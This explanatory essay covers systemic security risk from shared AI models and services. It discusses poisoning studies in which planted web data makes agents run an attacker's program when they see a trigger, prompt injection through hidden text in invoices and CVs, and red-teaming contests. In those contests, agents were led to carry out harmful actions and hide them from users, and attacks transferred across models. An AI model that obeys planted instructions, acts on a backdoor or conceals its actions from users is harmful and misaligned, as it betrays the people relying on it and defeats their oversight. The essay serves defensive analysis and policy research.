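# Systemic risks of exploiting AI systems at scale, and what AI security governance should require

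## What it means to exploit an AI system, and why shared parts matter

Organisations of every kind now run AI products, many of which are built on the same few models, software libraries and online services. A weakness, or vulnerability, in one of these shared parts may therefore let an attacker into many organisations at once. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Systemic risk here means the risk of harm to many organisations together, either because they depend on the same faulty part or because damage spreads from one to the next.

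Suppose a company sells an email assistant to a thousand firms, from dental practices to a regional bank. Each firm has its own mailbox and settings, so there are a thousand deployments, where a deployment means one AI system in use at one organisation or by one user. All of them send their text to the same rented model, run the same open-source library and open mailboxes through the same account system. An attacker discovers that a sentence hidden in an invoice makes the assistant forward private mail to an outside address. Because the trick doesn't depend on who the customer is, the same invoice may work at all thousand firms, and each attempt after the first takes the attacker almost no extra effort.

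### Three layers to attack

An attack on an AI system can start at any of three layers. The model layer is the model and the data it learned from. The software layer is the surrounding code that feeds text to the model, stores its memory and passes its output on. The access layer consists of the accounts, permissions and tools through which the system reaches mailboxes, databases or the web. A system that acts through such tools is an AI agent.

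The layers need separate treatment because their repairs differ. A developer retrains or replaces a faulty model, a maintainer updates a faulty library, and an administrator cancels a stolen key. The stolen key would have opened the mailbox however robust the model was. *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, attributes most real-world failures to the "glue code" that connects the parts, rather than to the model. The guide gives no count, so this is only a practitioner's judgement.

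Data poisoning is an attack on the model layer in which someone plants material in the training data to make the finished model misbehave. This is feasible because developers collect much of that data from the open web. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes how an attacker can buy web domains that appear in a published list of training sources and replace their content.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested such planting on models of three sizes. They trained each model from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, 0.1% of which came from planted documents, then trained it further on clean data to act as an agent that issues commands on a computer. The agents behaved normally until they encountered a trigger, a file path containing a certain company's name, and then issued a command to fetch and run the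 attacker's program. Over 32 tries per prompt, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once on 92.7% of prompts, and the smallest on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's rate fell to 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command, and they scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a buyer's acceptance test would not have revealed the backdoor.

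Even a 0.1% share amounts to 100 million tokens here, and the experiment relied on the assumption that the planted text reached the training set. A cruder attack needs less planted text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger that disables the model, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion parameters, but 100 documents were too few.

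A supply-chain attack compromises a supplier's software or service to reach its users. AI products share this risk with other software, as NIST points out, and they also depend on new kinds of suppliers who publish datasets, ready-made models and plug-ins. Even a model file can be dangerous, since some formats allow hidden code to run when a program loads the file.

### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

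Prompt injection requires no access to the training data or to any supplier. The attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as the hidden sentence in the invoice, and the system follows them against its user's interest. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The planted text influences the model, but the damage comes through the access layer. If the system can use tools, the worst case is that the attacker can do anything those tools allow.

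In SQL injection, a similar problem in databases, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved it with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the visitor's text arrives, so the database cannot mistake the text for a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this solution does not carry over to language models because natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that separates commands from data, and because developers train models to follow instructions wherever they occur. The firm's orders and the stranger's invoice reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers can put labels around the invoice, which helps, but the labels are also tokens in that sequence, and an attacker can forge them.

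Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) formalize this observation as a theorem in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*.

- A model converts each token into the same list of numbers whether it came from the developer or from a stranger. Anyone guessing the origin from the numbers, with both origins equally likely, errs at a rate of at least ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce identical distributions and 1 when these do not overlap at all. Words such as "you" and "should" occur in both, so TV stays below 1 and some error remains.
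- The model mixes information from all parts of its input, so the stranger's text enters the computation that decides whether to refuse a request or call a tool.
- Training covers a finite number of examples, while the same request can take infinitely many forms.

So nothing inside this shared pipeline can guarantee that such decisions depend only on what a text means and never on how someone has encoded it. This result has three limits. The overlap is a fact for single tokens, but Pant and colleagues assume it for the model's deeper internal states, which take context into account. Their theorem also concerns disguised wording, whereas the line in the CV was plain English. Finally, the theorem rules out a perfect guarantee but doesn't show how often attacks succeed.

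The theorem's exceptions are more useful in practice. It does not cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that let a program outside the model decide whether a tool may be used. David C recommends the second kind of safeguard and passes on the rule that a system reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. An assistant reading a stranger's invoice would then be unable to forward the firm's mail. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) finds a similar limit for protective wrappers that alter prompts smoothly and let every safe prompt through unchanged. Its result likewise does not cover hard blocklists, output filters or human review. Falling outside these results does not make a design safe. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), security researcher Ariel Fogel described attacks that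 were made easier by a list of approved commands, because the list already included the commands the attacker needed.

Developers have made prompt injection much harder. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a given test. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 model was zero across 129 browser scenarios with two added protections on. One scans incoming text for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the rate was 3.7%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against the previous version.

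These numbers are good for a single firm facing a single attacker, but they are less reassuring when a thousand firms run the same assistant. Zero successes in 129 trials would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, even if real attacks resembled the tested ones. An attacker can also buy a copy of the product, test attacks in private until one works, and send only that one to the other firms.

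### The systemic argument

That last step, from one success to many, rests on four premises. Below, "shared component" means a model, dataset, library, service or account system that many deployments depend on.

1. Deployments share components.
2. A weakness in a component reaches the deployments that use it.
3. Attackers can reuse one exploit cheaply.
4. Defenders cannot find and fix every copy in time.

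Sharing is the easiest to establish. In the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts with nominees from over 30 countries and international bodies, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. They call this a source of "single points of failure" because a fault in one model can carry over to every application that depends on it and harm several sectors at once. In this passage they reason from the structure of the market and cite no attack that has had this effect.

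In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched open-source code for the names of 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged on Hugging Face, a public library of models. They found 3,757 of the names, in 5,040 code repositories. One model that judges the sentiment of a text appeared in 449 repositories and 82 public web applications, and other developers had built 24 models on it. Only four of the 24 had moved to a safer file format.

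It is less clear whether the weakness reaches all these users. A model's name in code does not prove that anyone loads the model or that an attacker has used it, and the flagged model with the most references was one that Hugging Face made for automated testing. The harm also depends on local settings. In the invented example, a firm that lets its assistant read mail but not send it loses much less than other firms with the same flaw.

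The attacker in the example can reuse one attack on every customer because they all have the same model. Reuse is harder when the targets run different models. NIST observes that techniques for getting around a model's restrictions are often common to different kinds of model. An attack made for one model that also works on another is said to transfer, and public contests have provided some measurements of how often this happens. Bengio and colleagues suggest that even separately built models may share vulnerabilities, since they seem to process information in similar ways. This is still a hypothesis about security, because the two works they cite for it are about similarities in how models represent information internally, not about attacks.

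It is reasonable to hypothesize that different AI systems share weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recalls a classic experiment in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports growing evidence of shared weaknesses across AI models. A monoculture here means a population of systems so similar that one attack works on most of them. This similarity makes losses occur together, even if it doesn't raise the average loss.

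Some direct evidence supports the premise that repair is slow. Nguyen and colleagues found that thousands of projects still referred to models that had public warnings about them, and none of the recurring coding patterns they extracted included a check on where the model came from. Repair is also unwelcome to those who must carry it out because, as Bengio and colleagues note, fixing a model already in use disrupts the operations built around it.

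### Shared cause and spread

Harm can reach many organisations in two ways, and which defence is worth paying for depends on how the harm reaches them. With a shared cause, all the organisations are exposed from the start because they depend on the same part, even if they have no contact with one another. An attacker can strike them all in one night or choose a single target, such as a bank. Disconnecting one organisation protects only that organisation.

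When an incident spreads, the compromise of one firm leads to the compromise of another. The assistant at one firm might copy the hidden instructions into its replies, which assistants at other firms then read, or a password stolen from a supplier might give access to its customers' systems. The connections between firms matter most in this case. The incident grows if each compromised firm leads on average to more than one other, and dies out if it leads to fewer. Narrower permissions and quickly cancelled passwords can lower that number even while the original flaw stays open, whereas against a shared cause they only limit what each firm loses. Spread and a shared cause can also combine, since an incident spreads faster when each new victim has the same weakness as the last.

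### Central repair

The main point against the systemic argument is that some shared components exist, for practical purposes, in one place. When a company hosts a model and rents out access to it over the internet, one repair protects every customer, including the dental practice that has no security staff and would never have heard of the flaw. The premise about slow repair can therefore be false for such components. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, relies on this ability to make repairs centrally. According to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*, the company concedes that prompt injection is unlikely ever to disappear, and it responds with layered defences, fast patch cycles and an AI trained to find new injections before outsiders do.

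Central repair works only after someone has noticed the attack, and it does not recover mail that has already been sent out. It fixes only the provider's part of the system, not a library the customer installed two years ago or permissions the customer set too broadly. The provider's power to change everyone's system at once would also be very useful to an attacker who gained control of it. Models that users download and run themselves cannot be repaired centrally. The publisher can post a corrected version, but each user has to download it.

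## The 2003 warning about Windows and the case for and against uniform software

Long before companies sold AI products, security specialists were debating whether the convenience of fixing every Microsoft Windows computer with the same repair justified the risk that they could all fail together. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven specialists including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, gave the best-known warning. It cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and concluded that most of the world's computers were open to the same attacks at the same time.

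The report's publisher, a trade association, had warned about Microsoft's dominance since the 1990s antitrust case, but it said the seven authors had reached their conclusions independently. Daniel Geer, the lead author, lost his job as chief technology officer of @Stake, a security company that had Microsoft as a client. *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) reports that both companies denied Microsoft had played any role in his departure.

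### The case against one operating system

Some computers are unique and indispensable, such as those that run airport flight control. Geer and colleagues thought an advanced society could protect these by concentrating money and trained people on them. They worried more about the ordinary machines at the edge of the network, whose owners knew little about security. An attack there could cascade, with each infected computer attacking the next. The Nimda and Slammer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, had spread fast because nearly all their targets had the same flaws, which left little to guess about each one.

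Spare equipment, such as a backup generator, is the usual protection against breakdowns because a random fault rarely strikes both machines. It doesn't protect computers that share a flaw, since the same attack works on all of them. Geer and colleagues concluded that only a mixture of different systems could limit a cascade of failures.

They also explained why patches were installed late. In 2003 Microsoft was issuing mandatory patches at a rate of one every six days, and some introduced new flaws. Many home users couldn't keep up, and operators of critical systems didn't dare install patches without testing them. The patch against Slammer had been available for six months when the worm struck.

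Geer and colleagues separately claimed that Windows was unusually badly built. They assumed that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code. From estimates that Microsoft's systems had four to six times as much code as their competitors, they inferred 15 to 35 times as many flaws, but they did not count them. This claim could become false as Microsoft improved its products, but the argument about uniformity would be unaffected, because a well-built system that everyone uses can still fail everywhere at once.

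Geer and colleagues wanted customers to be able to leave Microsoft. They proposed requiring the company to publish the specifications of the main interfaces in Windows and Office, so that others could build replacements for single parts. Microsoft might also have to withhold each new version of Office until equivalent Linux and Mac versions were ready. They did not want to split Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, since they expected that to produce two monopolies. They also proposed that users harmed by security flaws should be able to sue, and that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers installed in governments and critical industries.

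### The case for uniformity

Marcus Ranum, another security specialist, published a hostile reply to the report. In a later mailing-list post, Ranum (2005) called the concept of a software monoculture "ridiculous" and added that the cost of administering systems soars as they become more varied. Dave Aucsmith also raised cost in *Monoculture* (2003), an exchange with Geer. He pointed out that companies standardise to save on buying, running and maintaining computers, and that a firm with several systems would have to develop its own applications for each. He noted that airlines do not buy many types of aircraft just to make it less likely that one design defect grounds the whole fleet.

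In a 2004 debate with Geer, Microsoft's security strategist, Scott Charney, used Southwest Airlines to illustrate the case for uniform software (Krazit, 2004, *Usenix: Experts Debate Security through Diversity*). He said Southwest flew only Boeing 737s so that any of its pilots or mechanics could work on any of its planes, and accepted that one order from the regulator could ground them all. Firms with a single software supplier, he argued, likewise found it easier to distribute patches and train staff. Geer answered that some people would always fail to patch and that their infected machines would attack everyone else's, so only those with a different system would be safe.

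The airline example shows that the two sides were partly talking about different kinds of diversity. Southwest's uniform fleet is tolerable for travellers because other airlines fly other planes. Similarly, an industry can be diverse even if each firm uses only one system, and then no firm has to pay for two sets of experts. Most of the cost objections concern variety within one firm, so they have less force against Geer's cap when it applies to a whole industry, although somebody would still have to decide which firms must switch.

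Charney's better objection to the cap came from the Slammer worm. According to Fisher, he pointed out that Slammer's traffic measurably slowed the Internet even though the worm infected only a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on it. He argued that if so few machines can do that, the world would need millions of operating systems rather than two. A different operating system protects a computer from infection but not from congestion on the network it uses.

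Cowan (2003) observed in a mailing-list post that variety works well against random faults, but that an intelligent adversary can defeat two different systems with about twice the effort of defeating one, and the defender also spends about twice as much to run both. Securosis' *Ranum’s Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) added that smaller suppliers would not necessarily write safer software, because the same kinds of mistake occur in all software. Securosis thought the Internet had survived years of break-ins mainly because companies were good at restoring their systems afterwards.

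Some kinds of variety add little work for administrators. *Risks of Monoculture* (2004), a column in the magazine Communications of the ACM, proposed giving each customer a copy of a program that does the same job with different underlying code, so that an attacker would probably need a new exploit for each version. The column acknowledged that this cannot help with flaws in a protocol that all computers must share to communicate. Microsoft later added some of this variety to Windows by randomising where it places programs in memory. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Geer felt "total vindication" at the company's direction.

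### Schneier's second thoughts

Seven years after signing the report, Schneier still thought monocultures were dangerous, but his *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) identified three flaws in the original analysis. First, computers with the same operating system differ in their networks, firewalls, antivirus programs and patches. Even the virulent Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, one system secured by experts is safer than two run by people who know each less well. Third, two systems offer little diversity compared with the hundreds of varieties of potato in South America, and an attacker can enter a mixed network through whichever system is weaker. He concluded that protecting the existing infrastructure mattered even more than diversifying it.

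How much the weaker system matters depends on what the attacker wants. A second operating system gives the attacker another way in if breaking into any one machine is enough to reach a firm's secrets. But when the harm depends on how many hospitals stop working on the same day, a second system may keep half of them open.

### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose that each of 1,000 deployments has a 1% chance of compromise in a given year. The average is ten compromises a year, whether or not the deployments have anything in common. If they fail independently, the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year is from the average, is about 3.1, and nearly every year has between one and twenty compromises. If a single shared cause compromises either all of them or none, 99 years in 100 have no compromises and the remaining year has 1,000, which makes the standard deviation about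 99.5.

Most real cases lie somewhere between. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

Var(X) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where X is the number of compromised deployments, N is the number of deployments and p is each one's chance of compromise. The symbol ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two of them: 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fall together. One deployment alone has a variance of p(1 − p), and N independent ones have N times that. Correlation adds ρp(1 − p) for each deployment paired with each of the N − 1 others. With 1,000 deployments there are 999,000 such terms, so even a weak correlation matters.

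| Correlation ρ | Average compromises a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

A good record is weak evidence of safety when compromises share a cause. If ρ is 1, there is a 90% chance of going ten years without a compromise.

The same arithmetic can test the 50% cap. If the 1,000 deployments are split equally between two systems that fail independently, each taking down all its users, the chance of losing all 1,000 in one year falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of losing at least 500 nearly doubles, to 1.99%. The standard deviation of the number lost falls only to about 70, and it would take a hundred separate systems to bring it down to 10. So Schneier was right that two systems are far from real diversity, and Geer and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the cap would "moot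 monoculture risk". The cap would still make total failure much rarer, provided that nobody attacks both systems at once, as Cowan's adversary might well do.

### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world, with no attacker involved. Zuckerman (2024), in *When monoculture leads to monofailure*, compared the outage to the Irish potato famine and blamed the pursuit of efficiency for making computing more fragile than necessary.

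The outage weakens one reply to Geer. Aucsmith and Schneier had both listed antivirus software among the things that make otherwise identical computers differ, but in this case the computers shared the protective software that failed. The fault also arrived through the fast distribution of updates, one of the main benefits of uniformity. The outage clearly shows that shared software can make many computers fail together, but it doesn't show how easily an attacker could have caused the same damage, and the fault reached each computer from the supplier instead of spreading between customers.

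### From operating systems to AI

Geer and colleagues blamed the Windows monoculture on a monopolist that locked its customers in. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that firms may end up in a monoculture without that pressure. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either an algorithm available to both or its own human judges. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. The algorithm gives both firms the same ranking, while their human judges make independent errors.

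Under fairly general conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, even though the two firms together would hire better people if both relied on their human judges. When both use the algorithm, the second firm chooses from what remains of the same list, without the benefit of a fresh opinion. This hiring model doesn't include breakdowns or attacks, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a security failure is. It explains why a firm's sensible choice of the best available AI model can leave everyone worse off. *Risks of Monoculture* had made the same point informally about operating systems, calling it a "tragedy of the (security) commons".

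*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adds attackers to the analysis. Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They calculate the expected harm from a single AI agent as the probability of a harmful action times its severity times the number of things the agent can reach, following the way banks calculate expected losses on loans. They then consider a fleet of agents built on one model and look at the average loss in the worst cases. Adding more agents would smooth out the losses if the agents were independent, but because they share a model, the loss has a floor that remains however large the fleet grows.

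The variance formula behaves in the same way. As N grows, the standard deviation of the *share* of deployments compromised falls toward √(ρp(1 − p)) but not below it. With p at 1% and ρ at 0.01, the standard deviation is about one percentage point whether there are a thousand deployments or a million.

Nagaraj and Lee find that dividing the fleet into separate segments can limit spread from agent to agent but does not lower this floor. A deliberate attacker increases the risk when the gain from an attack grows with the fleet but its cost does not, because a larger fleet is then a better target. Firms that could infect one another also spend too little on prevention, since part of the benefit goes to others. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend limiting dependence on any single model in advance, and argue that monitoring cannot replace this. Their argument about monitoring rests partly on the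 assumption that review cannot stop an irreversible action. That assumption would not hold for an email assistant that waits for a person to approve every message, unless the approval counts as prevention.

The numbers in the paper are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee say the central open problem is fitting them to real deployments, so a regulator cannot use the model to determine whether ρ for today's AI products is closer to 0.001 or 0.5. Researchers have begun to measure how much groups of AI models share weaknesses, but converting that measure into a correlation between yearly losses would also require data on attackers, permissions and repairs.

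### How insurers have responded

An insurer that covered the 1,000 deployments for $1 million each would expect $10 million in claims a year, whether the losses were independent or shared one cause. If the losses are independent, $20 million in reserve will pay the claims in more than 99 years out of 100. If they all share one cause, the insurer needs $1 billion for the year it occurs.

According to *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not an upstream AI failure that produces thousands of claims at once. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that no insurer has yet credibly priced that risk, which it compares to terrorism or a pandemic.

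Many insurers have asked to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for much of the American market, published six forms excluding generative AI. TechRepublic's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* (2025) reported that by November three large insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, were asking regulators to let them limit their exposure. AIG told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. CSIS cites an April 2026 report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests, and counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for exclusions in 2026. In July, Insurance Journal (2026) described insurers' growing interest in three of the ISO forms.

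Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the most detailed count, with 4,078 state-level records up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. The figures come from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes the 2,369 as "filed" and says that the rollout of AI exclusions has so far been limited. These counts of regulatory records do not measure how many customers have an exclusion in their own policy.

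The exclusions are also imperfect evidence about shared security failures. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the three main ISO forms apply to general liability policies and remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. That description fits a chatbot's defamatory answer better than it fits stolen mail. Insurers also have reasons to withdraw other than correlated losses. CSIS reports that American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that insurers often cannot see which models their customers run.

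Older exclusions may matter more for a firm whose AI assistant leaks its email. Bloomberg Law warns that broad exclusions for cyber incidents and data loss, written without AI in mind, can also block a claim for such a leak. Some specialist insurers offer explicit AI cover. CFC added it to seven product lines in June 2026, but CSIS puts the highest limits in this market at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

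## Two public contests that tested whether one attack works on many models

Insurers and regulators could better judge the risk of shared AI failures if they knew how often an attack made for one model also works on another. The most extensive public evidence on this comes from two contests that the security firm Gray Swan organised with AI developers and government institutes. Members of the public competed for prizes by trying to make AI agents misbehave, and researchers then reran successful attacks on other models.

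### The two contests

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first contest, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Entrants attacked agents in simulated workplaces without knowing whose model they faced. One agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records. Some entrants typed their attacks into the chat, and others planted instructions in material the agent would read. An attack succeeded if the agent broke its operator's rules, for instance by revealing another patient's records.

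Entrants eventually produced every targeted misbehaviour in every model. Planted instructions had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct chat. These averages must weight attempts unevenly, since both exceed the overall rate of about 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* gives rates from 1.5% to 6.7% for individual models.

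*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of the second contest. This contest covered only planted instructions, and success was harder because the agent usually had to conceal the harmful action as well as carry it out. Users tend to read only an agent's final answer, so they may not notice an attack that leaves no sign there. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and text hidden in a marketing message makes the assistant mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

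| | Spring 2025 | Published March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the second contest, the agent used tools such as a shop's ordering system in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15 and operated a screen in eight. Entrants saw the whole conversation up to the planted text and knew which action they had to get the agent to take. The agent then had one turn to respond, in which it could use its tools several times.

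A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then graded the final answer from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 7, on up to three criteria, which always included concealment. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the program and two used only the language model.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates exclude four pilot scenarios. Entrants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the other 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded less often against Kimi K2, at 4.8% of attempts.

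Because of the concealment rule, these rates understate how often the agents did harm. If an assistant forwards a firm's private mail to a stranger, the firm is harmed even if the assistant then mentions it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the second check in about 53% of those cases, which gives the reported 8.5%. Opus 4.5's answer passed the second check in 24% of such cases, so it must have taken the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its reported rate.

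### Rerunning the attacks on other models

Dziemian and colleagues tested transfer in three steps.

1. They sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all.
2. They ran each attack once on the 13 contest models, including the one it had originally broken, and on two more, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that does not reason before it answers. Four models that cannot read images skipped the screen scenarios and faced 2,449 attacks.
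3. They grouped the results by the model each attack came from and the model it was tried on.

The collection contained 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the most robust model. On the other models, these worked in 44% to 81% of tries. Attacks that had broken other models rarely worked on Opus 4.5. None of the 276 that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on it, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a related model, although they worked in 25% to 64% of tries on weaker models. Of the attacks that had broken OpenAI's GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, or xAI's Grok 4, 1% to 5% worked on Opus 4.5 and more than 10% worked on each of the other models.

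Of all the attacks in the collection, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL and 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5. The 2.5% includes attacks that had already broken Opus 4.5. At least half of those worked again, so attacks that had originally broken other models must have worked on Opus 4.5 less than 2% of the time.

The 2025 contest had already shown that attacks that worked on robust models transferred best, and that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about that contest, Zou said 15% to 50% of attacks carried over to other models. The researchers also tried a selection of 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models, and most models failed in nearly every scenario within ten tries. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini did too, even though they had not been in the contest and entrants could not have tailored attacks to them.

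Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, whereas weaker models also fall for simpler tricks. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped to analyse the data, cautiously offers a similar explanation in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

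The scenarios may explain part of the pattern. The 44 attacks came only from scenarios in which someone had broken Opus 4.5, and those may be scenarios where any model is easy to fool. Researchers would have to compare attacks from different models within the same scenario to tell a strong attack from an easy scenario.

The sample is also small. A success rate of 44% on 44 attacks has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and more if several attacks are variants of one idea. All 276 Qwen attacks failed on Opus 4.5, which is firmer evidence. If the attacks were independent, that result would be unlikely with a true success rate much above 1%.

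One-way transfer complicates the old argument for software diversity. The arithmetic for splitting 1,000 deployments between two systems assumed that the systems fail independently. If half the firms use Opus 4.5 and half use a weaker model, an attack that breaks only the weaker model does not affect the Opus half, so the mixture limits the damage. But an attack that has broken Opus 4.5 will often work on the weaker model too, about as often as it would work a second time on Opus 4.5.

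Diversity therefore protects best against attacks that take few attempts to find. In the contest, a successful attack took about 12 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can make the extra attempts gets an attack that works on more models.

### One template, many scenarios

An attack can also work on new tasks with little rewriting. Dziemian and colleagues looked for such attacks using a program that turns each text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. They linked attacks whose lists were very similar and found five linked groups that each covered at least three scenarios.

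The largest group contained 63 nearly identical attacks, which together succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. All of them presented the planted text as the controls of a simulated world. One entrant wrote the whole group, and three other groups also had one author each. This is good evidence that reusing an attack takes little effort, since one person could use the same template against an assistant's mailbox and a programmer's code after changing a few words.

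The 63 successes cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of 21 scenarios and nine models, so they don't show that the template works everywhere. The 2025 contest provides a more direct test. A single template, with only the harmful request changed, succeeded against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in 58% of the scenarios and against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in 33%. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also found that most successful attacks were closely tailored to one model and one task.

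Knowing a general technique gave entrants only a small advantage. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in the second contest into 27 strategies, such as claiming authority or imitating the model's own reasoning. The best strategy succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, compared with about 3.2% for all attempts. Success must therefore have depended largely on the exact wording and how well it suited the scenario. Imitating the model's reasoning was among the three most successful strategies against OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and the open models, but the rest of the ranking differed between these groups.

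"Universal" has another meaning in tests of jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden help from a model. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a jailbreak as universal if it unlocks more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, even if it works on only one model. In July 2026, the same search found 448 such jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts show how much the models differed, but not whether an attack on Grok would also work on Gemini.

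### How the contest conditions affect the numbers

Entrants in the second contest had advantages that a real attacker usually lacks. They knew what the user had asked the assistant to do and which tools it had, which the sender of a malicious invoice rarely knows. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off the filters they normally place around their models, and most models ran without the reasoning step that users can turn on. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their attack success rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn.

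Attacks that continue over several turns may succeed more often. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) covers a test of 15 commercial models in which the attacker could respond to refusals. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from the low single digits in the single-turn test to nearly 25% over multiple turns. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly in the single-turn test but best of all under repeated pressure, so a ranking from one kind of test may not hold in the other. These attacks were made through conversation, and the results may differ for attacks that use planted text.

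Human entrants may also have missed many attacks that would have worked. OpenAI has trained an AI attacker called GPT-Red and tested it on a replica of the second contest. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios it had not trained on, while humans had succeeded in only a small share of them.

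The transfer figures are also biased because entrants could see an attack succeed on one model and adapt it for the next, so some attacks in the collection had in effect already passed a transfer test. The collection also includes only attacks that had worked at least once, so it can be used to measure how proven attacks perform on other models, but not to estimate how often a newly written attack would succeed.

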